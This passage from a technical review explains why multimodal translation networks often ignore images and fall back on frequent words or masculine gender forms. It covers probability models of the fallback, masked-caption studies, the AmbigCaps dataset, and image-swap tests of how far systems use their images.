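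*Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that, in industrial-style fault detection with colour and depth images, one input suppresses the other even though the suppressed one performs well alone, so training wastes a useful input. This is another difference from translation, where a photograph from Multi30K could not produce the translation by itself and a network loses little by shutting it out.

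The quality of the image features matters too. Li, Lv and colleagues replaced the colour words in Multi30K's captions with a blank token, so that only the photograph could supply the colour. On the 2016 German test set, a text-only network got 34% of the colours right by guessing. Gated fusion with ResNet-50 reached 36%, and the same gate with features from a stronger image network, a Vision Transformer, reached 42%. Letting each source word attend to separate patches of the image before the gate raised this to 65%. With complete captions, however, the stronger features did not clearly improve BLEU. A network can learn to ignore the image because the image features are poor or because the text already says nearly everything, and better features address only the first cause.

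The order of training may be another cause. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that the early phase of training largely determines how well a network combines its inputs. Its analysis suggests that training on text first and adding vision later, as developers of large models often do, produces networks that combine the two poorly. However, its experiments used pairs and sets of images, not text. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) reports a less pessimistic result for sound and video. It compares 25 combinations of how long to train on each input separately before training on both together. Some separate training helped the network combine them, but more was not always better.

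## Why the fallback is a frequent word, and how to recognise it in an example

When a sentence doesn't determine which word to use and the image has no influence, a network's choice depends only on its prior. In practice it writes the common word every time, rather than a rarer one now and then.

### How a tendency becomes a fixed answer

Suppose that among the training captions that resemble a given sentence, 60% have a man as their subject and 40% have a woman. A network that has learned these proportions gives "man" a probability of 0.6. A decoder that picks the most likely word then outputs "a man" for every such sentence, so the share of subjects who are men rises from 60% in the data to 100% in the output.

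Without the image, a decoder is right most often if it always picks the most likely word. Always writing "a man" is right 60% of the time. A decoder that sampled words in proportion to their probabilities would produce a realistic mix of men and women, but it would often match them with the wrong photographs and be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

Ive, Madhyastha and Specia (2019), in *Distilling Translations with Visual Awareness*, call this tendency the frequency bias. They note that 358 of the 1,000 captions in the 2018 German test set, and 438 in the French one, contain at least one word with several translations in the training data. Few of these cause trouble, because the rest of the caption often makes the meaning clear, and otherwise the most frequent translation is "by definition" correct in most cases. That last claim is slightly too strong. It assumes that each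 word's translations occur in the same proportions in the test sentences as in the training data. Even if they do, when a word has three translations with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, a decoder that always writes the first is wrong 60% of the time.

Most translation systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations instead of committing to one word at a time, and returns the one with the highest overall probability. This can change the fallback. Suppose a caption leaves open both who is drinking and what. The network gives "man" 0.6 and "dog" 0.4. After "man", "wine" and "beer" have 0.5 each, and after "dog", "water" has 0.9. Choosing word by word produces a man drinking wine, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search returns a dog drinking water, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The fallback is then the most probable sentence, which need not begin with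 the most probable word, but a system that ignores the image still writes it for every photograph.

### When the image changes the odds but not the word

A network can produce the same fixed answer even when it makes some use of the image. This is easier to see with odds than with probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one answer against another after seeing a photograph are the odds from the text multiplied by the strength of the visual evidence, which is how many times more likely such a photograph is under the first answer than under the second.

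In another invented example, the text alone makes the odds 3:1 that the subject is a man rather than a woman, a probability of 75%. The photograph is ten times as likely if the subject is a woman. A model that makes full use of the photograph should therefore favour "woman" by 10:3, a probability of 77%.

Now suppose that the network counts the evidence at less than full strength. One way to model this is to raise the evidence to a power α between 0 and 1:

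odds of woman to man = (1/3) · 10^α

The network uses the photograph fully when α = 1 and ignores it when α = 0. When α = 0.4, the evidence contributes a factor of only 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5, so "man" is still favoured by 3 to 2.5. The photograph lowers the probability of "man" only from 75% to 54%.

The word changes only when 10^α exceeds 3, which happens at α ≈ 0.48. The more lopsided the prior, the later this point comes:

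| Odds from the text for the frequent word | Power needed for 10:1 evidence to change the word |
|---|---|
| 1.5:1 (60%) | 0.18 |
| 3:1 (75%) | 0.48 |
| 9:1 (90%) | 0.95 |
| 19:1 (95%) | 1.28, more than full use |

A network that makes moderate use of its images can therefore do well on words whose translations are about equally common and fail on words with one much more common translation. In the last row, the prior odds favour the frequent word by 19:1 and the image favours the other by only 10:1, so even a perfect system would write the frequent word. If the photograph does show a woman, the translation is wrong, but the error comes from an unclear photograph rather than a shortcut.

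No real network has a single such power, but the model explains why a network can make partial use of the image without becoming more accurate. Suppose that three quarters of the photographs show men, and that each photograph gives 10:1 evidence for one answer, which is right in 10 of 11 cases. Accuracy is then 75% for any α below 0.48, the same as if the network ignored the photographs, and 91% for any α above it. Real photographs vary in clarity, so accuracy would rise more gradually. To detect use of the image below the threshold, a researcher has to examine the network's probabilities as well as its output.

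### What a text-only system guesses

Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019) published outputs that show the prior in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*. They trained text-only and multimodal systems to translate Multi30K's English captions into French. They used source masking, replacing words in the captions with a blank token in both training and testing.

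One caption became "a [blank] drinks [blank] outside on the [blank]". The photograph shows a dog drinking water on the grass. The text-only system described a man drinking wine on the pavement ("un homme boit du vin dehors sur le trottoir"). A multimodal system that attends to regions of the image produced "un chien boit de l'eau dehors sur l'herbe", which matches the reference exactly.

The example of the man with his wine comes from a text-only system, so it shows the prior, meaning what the training captions make likely once the nouns are gone. Only output from a system that received the photograph could show that the system ignored it.

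The same two kinds of system produced the following translations, given in English. In the last three captions, the researchers had blanked out everything after the first few words.

| Caption | Text-only system | Multimodal system |
|---|---|---|
| a [blank] in a red [blank] plays in the [blank] | a boy in a red T-shirt plays in the snow | a boy in a red swimsuit plays in the water |
| two [blank] are driving on a [blank] | two men are cycling on a road | two cars are driving on a track |
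| a jockey riding his [blank] [blank] | a jockey on his bike | a jockey on his horse |
| girls are playing a [blank] [blank] [blank] | girls are playing a card game | girls are playing a football match |
| a fishing net on the deck of a [blank] [blank] | a fishing net on the terrace of a building | a fishing net on the deck of a boat |

The guess depends on the words that remain. The model guesses a man when the subject drinks and a boy when the subject plays. The guess doesn't follow common sense, since the model puts a jockey on a bike instead of a horse. Presumably the training captions contain far more people riding bikes than jockeys on horses, and the single rare word "jockey" wasn't enough to outweigh them.

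The fishing net example is the closest to the ambiguity that arises in practice in multimodal translation. The word "deck" was visible, and French has *pont* for the deck of a ship and *terrasse* for one attached to a house. Without the end of the caption, the text-only system chose the house meaning. The word "boat" in the complete caption would have made the correct meaning clear without a photograph.

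Several wrong words in one translation can come from a single guess. Once the decoder has written "un homme boit", it is more likely to add wine than it would be after "un chien boit". The three errors in that caption therefore don't show that the model failed in three separate ways.

The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often the prior is wrong. Ive and colleagues give a better idea of that, having blanked out words for people, such as "boy" or "biker", and checked 50 English–German translations by hand. A text-only network filled 43 of the 84 blanks correctly, and a network that revised its first draft using a list of objects detected in the photograph filled 51. Ive and colleagues observe that the models tend to associate men with sports and women with cooking, and are usually right.

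### When a multimodal system repeats the guess

The colour examples from Caglayan and colleagues come closer to showing a photograph that had no effect, because they include three systems that received it. One used the photograph only to set the network's initial state. The other two attended to regions of the photograph and combined them with the text in different ways. All three had to fill in colour words that the researchers had blanked out.

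| Missing colour | Text-only | First state | Attention, hierarchical | Attention, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes of a girl on a bench | pink | pink | black | black |
| Clothes of a man talking to a girl | black | black | white | white |
| Dog / umbrella | brown / blue | black / blue | black / blue | black / blue |
| Dancing woman's top / onlooker's shirt | blue / blue | blue / blue | red / red | red / red |
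| Dresses of three dancers | white | white | white | blue |

The system that used the photograph to set its first state repeated the text-only guess for six of the seven colours. The hierarchical attention system repeated it for two, and the direct attention system for one. This fits a possibility that Caglayan and colleagues raise, that the influence of an image fades when the image enters only at the start.

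A different answer can still be wrong, however. Over the 247 test captions with missing colours, the text-only system got 32.5% of the colours right, the first-state system 36.5% and the attention systems 44.5%, which is still less than half. The benefit is clear in a caption about a little girl who covers her face with a towel, where the text-only system guessed white and an attention system wrote blue, the colour in the reference.

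A repeated guess is ambiguous too, since the dancers' dresses may really be white. It is informative only when the photograph contradicts it, and even then the system may have tried to use the photograph and failed to make out the colour.

### Why an attention map does not settle the question

For systems that attend to regions of a photograph, researchers often print a map that highlights the regions with the most weight for a given word. If the map for *lunettes* highlights a pair of spectacles, the system gave that region the most weight, but it may not have used the photograph to choose the word.

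In the direct attention design, the network combines the weighted average of the region vectors, c_img, with a similar average for the source words, c_text:

c = W_text · c_text + W_img · c_img

W_text and W_img are learned matrices. The map shows only the weights that went into c_img. If the numbers in W_img are close to zero, the photograph contributes almost nothing to c, even if the map sharply highlights the spectacles. Words that don't need the photograph also get a map.

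Caglayan and colleagues divide each photograph into an 8 × 8 grid, but the image-recognition network combines information from a wide area to produce the region vector for each square. A bright square on the map therefore doesn't mean that the information came only from that square. The map also doesn't show what the network recognised there, such as whether it registered a dress as red or blue.

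Two of their examples show that where a system attends in the image does not always match how well it translates. In one, the caption describes a Boston terrier running on grass in front of a white fence. The multimodal system that saw complete captions kept its attention on the dog throughout, yet it translated "grass" and "fence" correctly because both words were in the text. Another system, trained with blanks, had to translate the caption with "terrier", "grass" and "fence" missing. Its attention moved to the background and then to the fence at the appropriate words, and it translated both correctly, but it rendered the Boston terrier as a *berger allemand*, a German shepherd.

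The other example is a caption with a spelling mistake, about a mother and "her young song". The system that saw complete captions translated it literally, as *sa jeune chanson*. Caglayan and colleagues remark in their conference slides that its visual attention barely changes during the sentence. The system trained with blanks, for which "mother", "song" and "day" were all hidden, attended to the right part of the photograph and wrote *son jeune enfant* ("her young child"). This fits with the second system having used the photograph, but "child" is also an obvious guess after "her young", so a text-only system might have written it too. The attention map can't show which explanation is right, but giving the system the same caption with a photograph of a woman and a puppy could.

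Good scores don't guarantee that the attention works properly either. In 2017, Delbrouck and Dupont compared several attention mechanisms for English–German translation in *An empirical study on the effectiveness of images in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation*. They beat the best scores on Multi30K at the time but still reported various kinds of misbehaviour by the system during translation.

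### Checking a single mistranslation

When a multimodal system writes a word that doesn't fit the photograph, five questions need answers before anyone can attribute the error to the language prior.

**Does the text determine the word?** One caption in Ive and colleagues' paper says that two men are working under the hood of "a white race car". A multimodal system translated the last words as *eines weißen Rennens*, "of a white race". This is an ordinary translation error, because the English says "car" and a competent text-only system would have got it right without the photograph. The "young song" is less clear-cut, because the text seemed to determine the word but was wrong. The system relied on the text there too, although *chanson* is not a frequent word for a mother's companion.

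**Is the output the word that the training data makes most likely?** Overall word counts can mislead because the most likely word depends on the rest of the sentence, as the example of the jockey on his bike shows. A better method is to give the sentence to a text-only system trained on the same data, though the result can be unstable when the text gives few clues. For a caption about a boy enjoying a summer day, with "boy" blanked out, one of Ive and colleagues' text-only networks wrote *homme* ("man") and another wrote *femme* ("woman"). Because networks can differ in this way when two words are almost equally likely, comparing several training runs is safer than relying on one.

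When a wrong translation matches the most frequent word, the match is stronger evidence of a fallback if there were many alternatives. If the only choices are "man" and "woman", every wrong translation for a photograph of a woman is "man", whatever caused the error. The opposite error is more informative, because a system that writes "woman" for a photograph of a man when the text makes "man" more likely cannot simply have fallen back on the more likely word. With ten possible wrong colours, a match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

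The test for grounding is to keep the sentence, substitute a photograph that shows the other meaning, and see whether the translated word changes. If it changes to fit the new photograph, something about the original one probably caused the error; if it doesn't, the choice wasn't grounded in the image.

Sometimes the image itself causes the error. In a caption about farmers harvesting rice, Ive and colleagues blanked out the word "field". A text-only network correctly wrote *Reisfeld* ("rice field"), but a network given a list of detected objects, including "person" and "clothing", wrote *Reishut* ("rice hat"). They attribute the mistake to the detected objects, so here the prior would have given a better answer than the image.

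A model can also choose the frequent word because it fails to recognise what is in the image. Caglayan and colleagues shrink each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels long and keep only the central square. A photograph 1.5 times as wide as it is high loses a third of its width, including anything near the left or right edge. A network that cannot see the deciding object has only the text to go on, so it will write the frequent word even if it would have used the object had it been visible. It helps to test recognition separately, for example by checking the detected objects or, if the system is a vision-language model, by asking it what the photograph shows.

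The reference translation may be wrong, so an example has to be checked against the photograph too. A caption in Ive and colleagues' paper describes a woman exercising in a white "shirt". The German translator first wrote *Shirt*, then changed it to *Pullover* after seeing the photograph, because the English word was inaccurate. A system that wrote *Pullover* from the start would lose points against the uncorrected reference, even though it described the photograph correctly. The same problem arises with German references that use *Wand* for an outdoor wall.

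These checks work together on another caption from Caglayan and colleagues, "a [blank] turns on the [blank] to pursue a flying [blank]". The text-only system wrote that a man turns on the beach to catch a flying frisbee. The multimodal system changed the man to a dog and the beach to grass, both of which match the reference, but it kept the frisbee where the reference has a ball.

The text doesn't specify the object, and the text-only system guessed "frisbee". Both systems also wrote *attraper* ("catch") although the verb in the caption is "pursue", which suggests that they reproduced a stock phrase about catching frisbees. So the multimodal system may have taken two nouns from the photograph and the third from text habits. But a ball in the air is small, and each square of the 8 × 8 grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the network may not have been able to make it out. A photograph of the same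 scene with a large, clearly visible ball would help to separate the two explanations, because poor vision would be a much less plausible one if the system still wrote "frisbee".

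## Masculine defaults and whether the image corrects them

Many languages require a translator to specify a gender that the source sentence leaves open. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "I have become a student". In Italian, a man uses *diventato* for "become" and a woman uses *diventata*. A system with no information about the speaker must still produce one of these forms, and it usually produces the masculine.

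Whether a masculine default is a mistake depends on what the system has to supply. Sometimes it has to supply a missing noun, as when a text-only system filled the gap in a masked caption with *un homme* ("a man"). That choice is wrong unless the photograph shows a man.

Some pronouns don't mark gender. Turkish uses *o* for "he", "she" and singular "they", so an English translation often has to add a gender. The default isn't always masculine. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) includes a Turkish sentence about child care that a system translated with "she".

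Grammatical agreement is harder to judge. "The doctor" becomes *il dottore* or *la dottoressa* in Italian, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms have to match. When the doctor's gender is unknown, the masculine is a common convention, and a human translator might well use it too. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) gives Spanish *sastre* (tailor) and French *soldat* (soldier) as examples of nouns with no feminine form. A masculine form is a clear error only if the text or image identifies a woman and the language has a feminine form for her.

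### Masculine defaults without an image

Text-only systems often use the masculine form even when the sentence shows the person is a woman. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* with pairs of English sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". The Italian translation should use *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he". They counted a pair as correct only if the system got both right, so a system that always uses the masculine scores zero.

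Three widely used translation models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, got 6.1%, 30.2% and 38.5% of the pairs right, respectively. Scores for single sentences are much higher. On the full test set, mBART chose the correct gender in 60.9% of sentences, but its accuracy was 83.2% for men and only 46.5% for women.

Most of the correct pairs involved professions associated with women, where the system only had to switch to the masculine for "he". None of the three models wrote *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. (That example is a hard one, because *la meccanica* usually means the science of mechanics.)

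*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) measures the masculine default by replacing "he" and "she" with "they". Llama 2, a general language model from 2023, used a masculine form in 85.3% of the translations whose gender the software could detect. TowerInstruct, a version with further training on translation and instructions, did so in 75.2%. TowerInstruct also got 36.7% of the he/she pairs right, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2. Because the masculine may be conventional in the "they" sentences, the 85.3% measures the strength of the default rather than an error rate. *ConGA* (2026) reports the same tendency in two translation systems based on large language models.

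Translation systems do respond to some gender cues. In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before nouns referring to women and "handsome" before nouns referring to men, and Google Translate's gender accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%. Putting "pretty" before "doctor" apparently made a feminine translation more likely than the pronoun "her" later in the sentence did.

Evidence from outside the text can also overcome the default. In speech translation, the speaker's voice plays a role similar to a photograph's. Conti and colleagues studied words that refer to the speaker and have masculine and feminine forms in Spanish, French or Italian. On average, the masculine form accounted for 68–71% of a word's occurrences in the training data. They then replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder received nothing from the recording. Its average preference for the masculine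 was 74–81%, stronger than the imbalance in the data.

With the recording restored, the same network got 77–81% of feminine words and 91–94% of masculine words right. In one sentence, the decoder alone gave the masculine *diventato* a probability of 0.85 relative to the feminine *diventata*, but with the woman's voice, *diventata* rose to 0.99. Networks of another design got only 39–50% of feminine words right, so access to a voice doesn't guarantee a system will use it well.

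A model may use the wrong gender form even when it encodes the speaker's gender. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) describes sentences in which a system used masculine forms for some words about a female speaker and feminine forms for others, although the researchers could read her gender from its internal vectors.

### Captions that need the photograph

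In 2021, Li and colleagues built a dataset in which gender can often be determined only from the photograph. They started from Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million images with English captions in which names had already been replaced with general terms such as "person" or "actor". They removed captions with nouns that reveal gender, such as "king" or "lady", and captions with professions that always occurred with pronouns of one gender, such as "football player". They then translated the rest into Turkish with Google Translate. The task was to translate the Turkish back into English, with the original caption as the reference.

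The reference is therefore an original caption of the image, unlike Multi30K's German training translations, and the machine translation removes information from the source.

The resulting dataset, AmbigCaps, has 91,601 sentences and 109,440 gendered English pronouns, or about 1.2 per sentence. Multi30K has only 4,181 such pronouns in 31,014 captions, or about one for every seven captions. Li and colleagues also translated Multi30K's English captions into Turkish for comparison.

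They trained a text-only network and two multimodal ones on each dataset. One multimodal network used gated fusion, and the other used concatenation, which places vectors for regions of the photograph alongside the text vectors that the decoder reads. They measured gender accuracy on captions whose pronouns were all male or all female, by checking whether the translation's pronouns had the same gender. The table gives averages over five training runs.

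| Dataset | Text-only | Gated fusion, matching images | Gated fusion, mismatched images | Concatenation, matching images | Concatenation, mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigCaps | 73.9% | 80.9% | 64.4% | 79.4% | 61.3% |
| Multi30K, Turkish–English | 67.0% | 72.2% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 73.6% |

On AmbigCaps, matching photographs raised gender accuracy by 7.0 points with gated fusion, and mismatched ones lowered it by 16.5 points from that higher level, which shows that the networks had learned to use the images. BLEU changed much less because a pronoun is only one word. Gated fusion gained 0.97 BLEU points over the text-only network and lost 1.71 when the images were mismatched.

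The Multi30K row shows that gender accuracy alone can't establish whether a model used the image. Both multimodal networks beat the text-only one by 5.2 points, almost as much as on AmbigCaps, but they did about as well with the wrong photographs, so the gain can't have come from seeing who was in the picture. Multi30K also has so few gendered pronouns that the score depends on a small number of captions.

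The networks trained on Multi30K for English–German translation also ignored their images. Mismatched images changed BLEU by at most 0.02 points on the ordinary test set and at most 0.25 on a separate set of sentences with ambiguous verbs. These networks had the same designs as those trained on AmbigCaps, so the difference in results came from the data. Li and colleagues leave open whether the number of ambiguous examples or their share of the dataset matters more.

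### Why a wrong photograph is worse than none

With mismatched images, gated fusion scored 9.5 points below the text-only network on AmbigCaps. A network that ignored its images would score the same with any photograph, so gated fusion was using the wrong photographs when it translated.

When the text favours "his" and "his" is correct, a text-only system gets the pronoun right. A multimodal system that also receives a clear photograph of an unrelated woman may write "her", because the image can outweigh the text. An unrelated photograph of a man would not cause this error.

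If men and women were equally common and the network used only the photograph, it would choose the right pronoun half the time when given unrelated photographs. Its accuracy with them was 64.4%, between 50% and the text-only 73.9%, as expected if it uses both the text and the photograph.

Training may worsen the effect of a wrong photograph. When a training photograph already shows the person's gender, the network gains less from learning weaker clues in the text, so it may be less able to use those clues when a photograph is wrong. Testing the trained network with blank images would help separate this effect from that of misleading images, but Li and colleagues report only results with swapped images.

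Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Visual Awareness in Multimodal Neural Machine Translation*, later trained gated fusion on AmbigCaps for longer and obtained a similar gender accuracy of 79.7%. They also tried adding training objectives that reward use of the image. These made the model much more sensitive to its images, increasing the BLEU loss from wrong or blank images from 3.3 to 8.3 points, but it chose pronouns only slightly better, with a gender accuracy of 80.7%.

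### Hiding random words

Li and colleagues also tried word dropout, which masks randomly chosen source words. It had some effect on the Turkish version of Multi30K. For the concatenation network, the BLEU loss from mismatched images rose from 0.25 to 0.90 points. Mismatched images had raised the network's gender accuracy by 1.4 points before word dropout, but lowered it by 3.5 points afterward. For gated fusion, swapping the images changed 192 translations instead of 20, but barely changed BLEU.

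With matching images, however, dropout lowered the concatenation network's gender accuracy from 72.2% to 68.7%, close to the text-only score. On AmbigCaps, dropout barely changed the effect of mismatched images on gender accuracy and lowered BLEU by more than a point for both designs. When translating a sentence already requires its image, hiding more words at random seems to remove useful text and teach the network little.

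### An interpreter with a webcam

AmbigCaps tests small networks on written captions. Fantinuoli (2025), in *Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting*, tested the same idea with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, in a prototype that translates speech and watches the scene through a webcam. The test had 120 short utterances, each with an image, divided equally between three kinds of ambiguity:

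- **Word meaning:** the Italian *Passami la chiave* asks for either a key or a wrench.
- **Gender:** "doctor" can become *dottore* or *dottoressa*.
- **Sentence structure:** in "Paul bought green shirts and shoes", the shoes may or may not be green.

GPT-4o translated each utterance under four conditions: alone, with a written description of the scene, with the image, and with a description of an unrelated scene. Each item had two equally likely readings, so guessing would be right half the time.

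| Ambiguity | Speech only | With description | With image | With wrong description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 52.5% | 85.0% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
| Gender | 57.5% | 70.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Sentence structure | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

(The paper's paragraph on gender attaches some of these figures to the wrong conditions. The next paragraph repeats them with labels that fit the paper's discussion.)

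For gender, the description raised the number of correct translations from 23 to 28 out of 40. That is better than guessing, but the improvement over speech alone could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The description helped more with word meaning, where it added 13 correct answers. A plausible reason for the difference is that several descriptions left out a person's gender even though the image showed it, as Fantinuoli found. The prompt had asked for a general account of the scene, and a description that just mentions "a doctor" doesn't help in choosing between *dottore* and *dottoressa*. Asking for the person's gender might help, but Fantinuoli didn't test this.

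Fantinuoli concludes that misleading context did no harm compared with speech alone. For gender, however, correct answers fell from 23 to 20, and a sample of 40 is too small to rule out real harm. The test was also mild, because a description of an unrelated scene may not mention anyone's gender. Most captions in AmbigCaps involve a man or a woman, so a swapped photograph is more likely to point to the wrong pronoun.

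### Gender errors in captioning

Image captioning shows that a system can get gender wrong even when the image is its main input. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) trained a captioning network on photographs with about three men for every woman. The network used a word of the wrong gender for 34.1% of the women and 4.2% of the men. Showing it women and men equally often during training lowered the error for women only to 33.8%, perhaps because particular objects still tended to appear with one gender. When captions mentioned a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans referred to a man, compared with 81% of the network's.

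A model could also choose the correct gendered word using the wrong part of the image. The researchers covered one region of each photograph at a time and measured how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The region that mattered most was on the person in only 43% of cases. The models trained on AmbigCaps could have learned similar habits, since choosing "his" based on a motorcycle in the image rather than on the person would also raise gender accuracy.

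Captions have improved since 2018. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six vision-language models and found that their caption error rates for men and women differed by less than two percentage points. But neutral words such as "person" counted as correct, and they aren't an option when a language requires a gender.

In a second task, the models saw a photograph of two people and had to continue a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". MiniCPM-o 2.6's error rate was 45 points higher for women than for men, while Phi-3.5-vision's was 36 points higher for men. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was under 4 points. This task is closer to translation than captioning is, and the results suggest that good captions are weak evidence of how a model will choose a pronoun.

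### What a photograph can show about gender

Many photographs don't show a person's gender clearly. *BioPro* (2025) uses a labelled set of images from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. About a quarter of the set (3,410 images) is labelled "unsure", for example because the person is facing away, and the other 10,780 images have a clear label.

When an image leaves a person's gender unclear, models again fall back on a default. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, showed generated images of faceless figures at work to four models. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four almost always used gender-neutral words. When asked to guess "male" or "female", all four called 88–97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. Changing the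 clothes from blue to pink weakened the male associations in the models' internal vectors, a response to a colour stereotype.

Reference captions can contain the same guesses. Burns and colleagues note that annotators sometimes called a snowboarder a man when the picture gave no evidence of gender. A system trained to reproduce such captions learns the annotators' assumptions, and then scores higher on gender accuracy when it repeats them.

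Even a clear photograph shows only how someone looks. Burns and colleagues stress that their labels describe outward appearance and not identity, since nobody asked the people in the pictures how they identify. Conti and colleagues similarly object to inferring gender from a voice, which could harm speakers whose voices don't fit expectations. They suggest using neutral wording or letting users state their pronouns instead. Another option is to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation, as Google Translate began doing for some sentences in 2018.

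## Swapping the image and hiding the words

When Li, Ataman and Sennrich gave the AmbigCaps networks the wrong photographs, accuracy fell, which showed that the networks had been using the images. Elliott (2018) introduced this test in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation* and recommended it for every multimodal system.

The 2017 competition left it unclear whether images helped. Three teams entered their systems both with and without images. The University of Le Mans did better with images, Oregon State University did better without them, and the result for Charles University in Prague depended on the target language. *Findings of the Second Shared Task on Multimodal Machine Translation* reports that nearly all the systems human judges ranked highest were multimodal. But those systems also differed in their networks and training, so the ranking can't isolate the effect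 of the images. In the acknowledgements, Elliott recalls telling a colleague that the human ranking was indisputable evidence for images, and admits no longer being sure.

### A measure of image awareness

Let x be the source sentence, y the reference translation, v the matching image and v̄ a mismatched one. E is any score that is higher for better performance. For one sentence, a system's image awareness is

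a = E(x, y, v) − E(x, y, v̄)

and for a whole test set it is the average of these differences. A positive average means that the system did better with the matching images.

Elliott uses two versions of E. In the METEOR version, the system translates the sentence once with each image, and METEOR scores both translations against the reference. In the probability version, E is p(y | x, v), the probability the system assigns to the reference, so the system doesn't need to produce a translation. This version can detect an image's effect on the probabilities even when it is too small to change the translation.

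The probability version has its own weakness, which is that whole-sentence probabilities are tiny. Twelve words with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.0002, and an image that doubles the probability of one word adds just another 0.0002. Easy sentences have higher probabilities, so a few of them can dominate the average. Logarithms would avoid this, because doubling a word's probability would add one bit in every sentence.

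Elliott tested three systems trained on Multi30K's German translations, using the 1,014 development captions and shuffling the photographs among them five times. For each shuffle, Elliott used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tended to go in one direction, then combined the five p-values with Fisher's method. A system passed if the combined p-value was 0.005 or less.

| How the image enters | METEOR, matching | METEOR, mismatched | METEOR version | Probability version |
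|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies target words | 57.3 | 57.3 | fails (p = 0.53) | passes (p < 0.0001) |
| Sets the decoder's first state | 57.0 | 56.8 | passes (p = 0.0003) | fails (p = 0.77) |
| Attention to regions | 55.0 | 53.3 | passes (p < 0.0001) | passes (p < 0.0001) |

Two systems pass each version of the test, but only the attention system passes both. According to the abstract on the publisher's page, one of the three systems is sensitive to the images, but the paper itself gives the number as two.

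The lower count is safer because Fisher's method assumes that the five p-values are independent, but every shuffle uses the same scores for the matching images. Five p-values of about 0.04 would give the first-state system's combined METEOR result, so a typical single shuffle would have missed the threshold. For the system that multiplies target words, the equivalent single-shuffle p-value on the probability version is about 0.005, right at the threshold. For the attention system, it is about one in a million on METEOR and far smaller on probability.

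The attention system also has the lowest METEOR score of the three, even with the right photographs. It is the only one that keeps track of where things are in the picture, and Elliott suggests that attending to particular regions may be crucial. The training data may also explain the results, since the German translators never saw the photographs. Elliott planned to repeat the test in French, where the translators did see them, but could not get trained models for all three systems.

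### Help from the right image, harm from the wrong one

Dutta Chowdhury and Elliott (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Textual Adversaries in Multimodal Machine Translation*, repeated the swap on the 2017 test set and added a text-only system, which scored 51.5 METEOR. With matching images, the first-state system scored 51.5, the system that multiplies target words scored 52.1, and the attention system scored 48.2. Wrong images raised the first two scores slightly and lowered the attention system's by 2.0 points. The attention system was the only one that clearly responded to its images, and even with matching images it scored 3.3 points below the text-only system.

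This is possible because image awareness is the sum of two effects. Write E(x, y) for the score without an image:

E(x, y, v) − E(x, y, v̄) = [E(x, y, v) − E(x, y)] + [E(x, y) − E(x, y, v̄)]

The first bracket measures how much the right image helps, and the second measures how much a wrong one hurts. For the attention system, the sum is −3.3 + 5.3 = 2.0. The text-only system is a separate network and may simply be better at German, so the −3.3 doesn't mean that the photographs did damage. Still, an image awareness of 2.0 doesn't show that images improved the translations.

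One of Elliott's examples, the caption "Man with Mardi Gras beads around his neck holding pole with banner", shows the same thing. With the right photograph, the attention system's translation described a man with a bald head. With a wrong one, it described a man in a Hawaiian shirt. Neither translation mentions the beads. Their METEOR scores were 45.9 and 40.9 respectively, so the caption counts as five points of image awareness, even though the right photograph didn't help the system translate the phrase about the beads.

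Vision-language models allow a cleaner comparison, since the same model can translate with or without an image. *VIDA* (2026) describes a set of English captions, for translation into Chinese, whose ambiguities only the image can settle. A separate model judges whether the translation gives each ambiguous phrase its intended meaning, and an item counts as resolved if every phrase passes. Qwen3.5-27B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, had these results on the 1,148 test items:

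| Image | COMET | Items resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 86.4 | 46.5% |
| None | 84.6 | 38.1% |
| Mismatched | 84.6 | 36.1% |

The right image helped with 8.4% of the items, and a wrong one hurt a further 2.0%, a net difference of 23 items that could be chance. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B had similar results, at 44.5%, 36.2% and 34.4%. Most of these models' image awareness therefore comes from the right image helping rather than a wrong one doing harm. On AmbigCaps, by contrast, wrong images hurt gated fusion more than the right ones helped it.

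Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words Alone*, found even less harm from random images when models translated Chinese social-media posts into English. In one post, the word 单反, which usually means a single-lens reflex camera, appears beside a photograph of a tennis player and means a one-handed backhand. On posts like this, where the image supplies the meaning, four model configurations averaged 1.95 out of 3 without an image, 1.94 with a random image and 2.24 with the right one. The researchers selected posts that a Gemini model had translated better with the image, which explains part of the gain from the right image but not why random images did so little harm.

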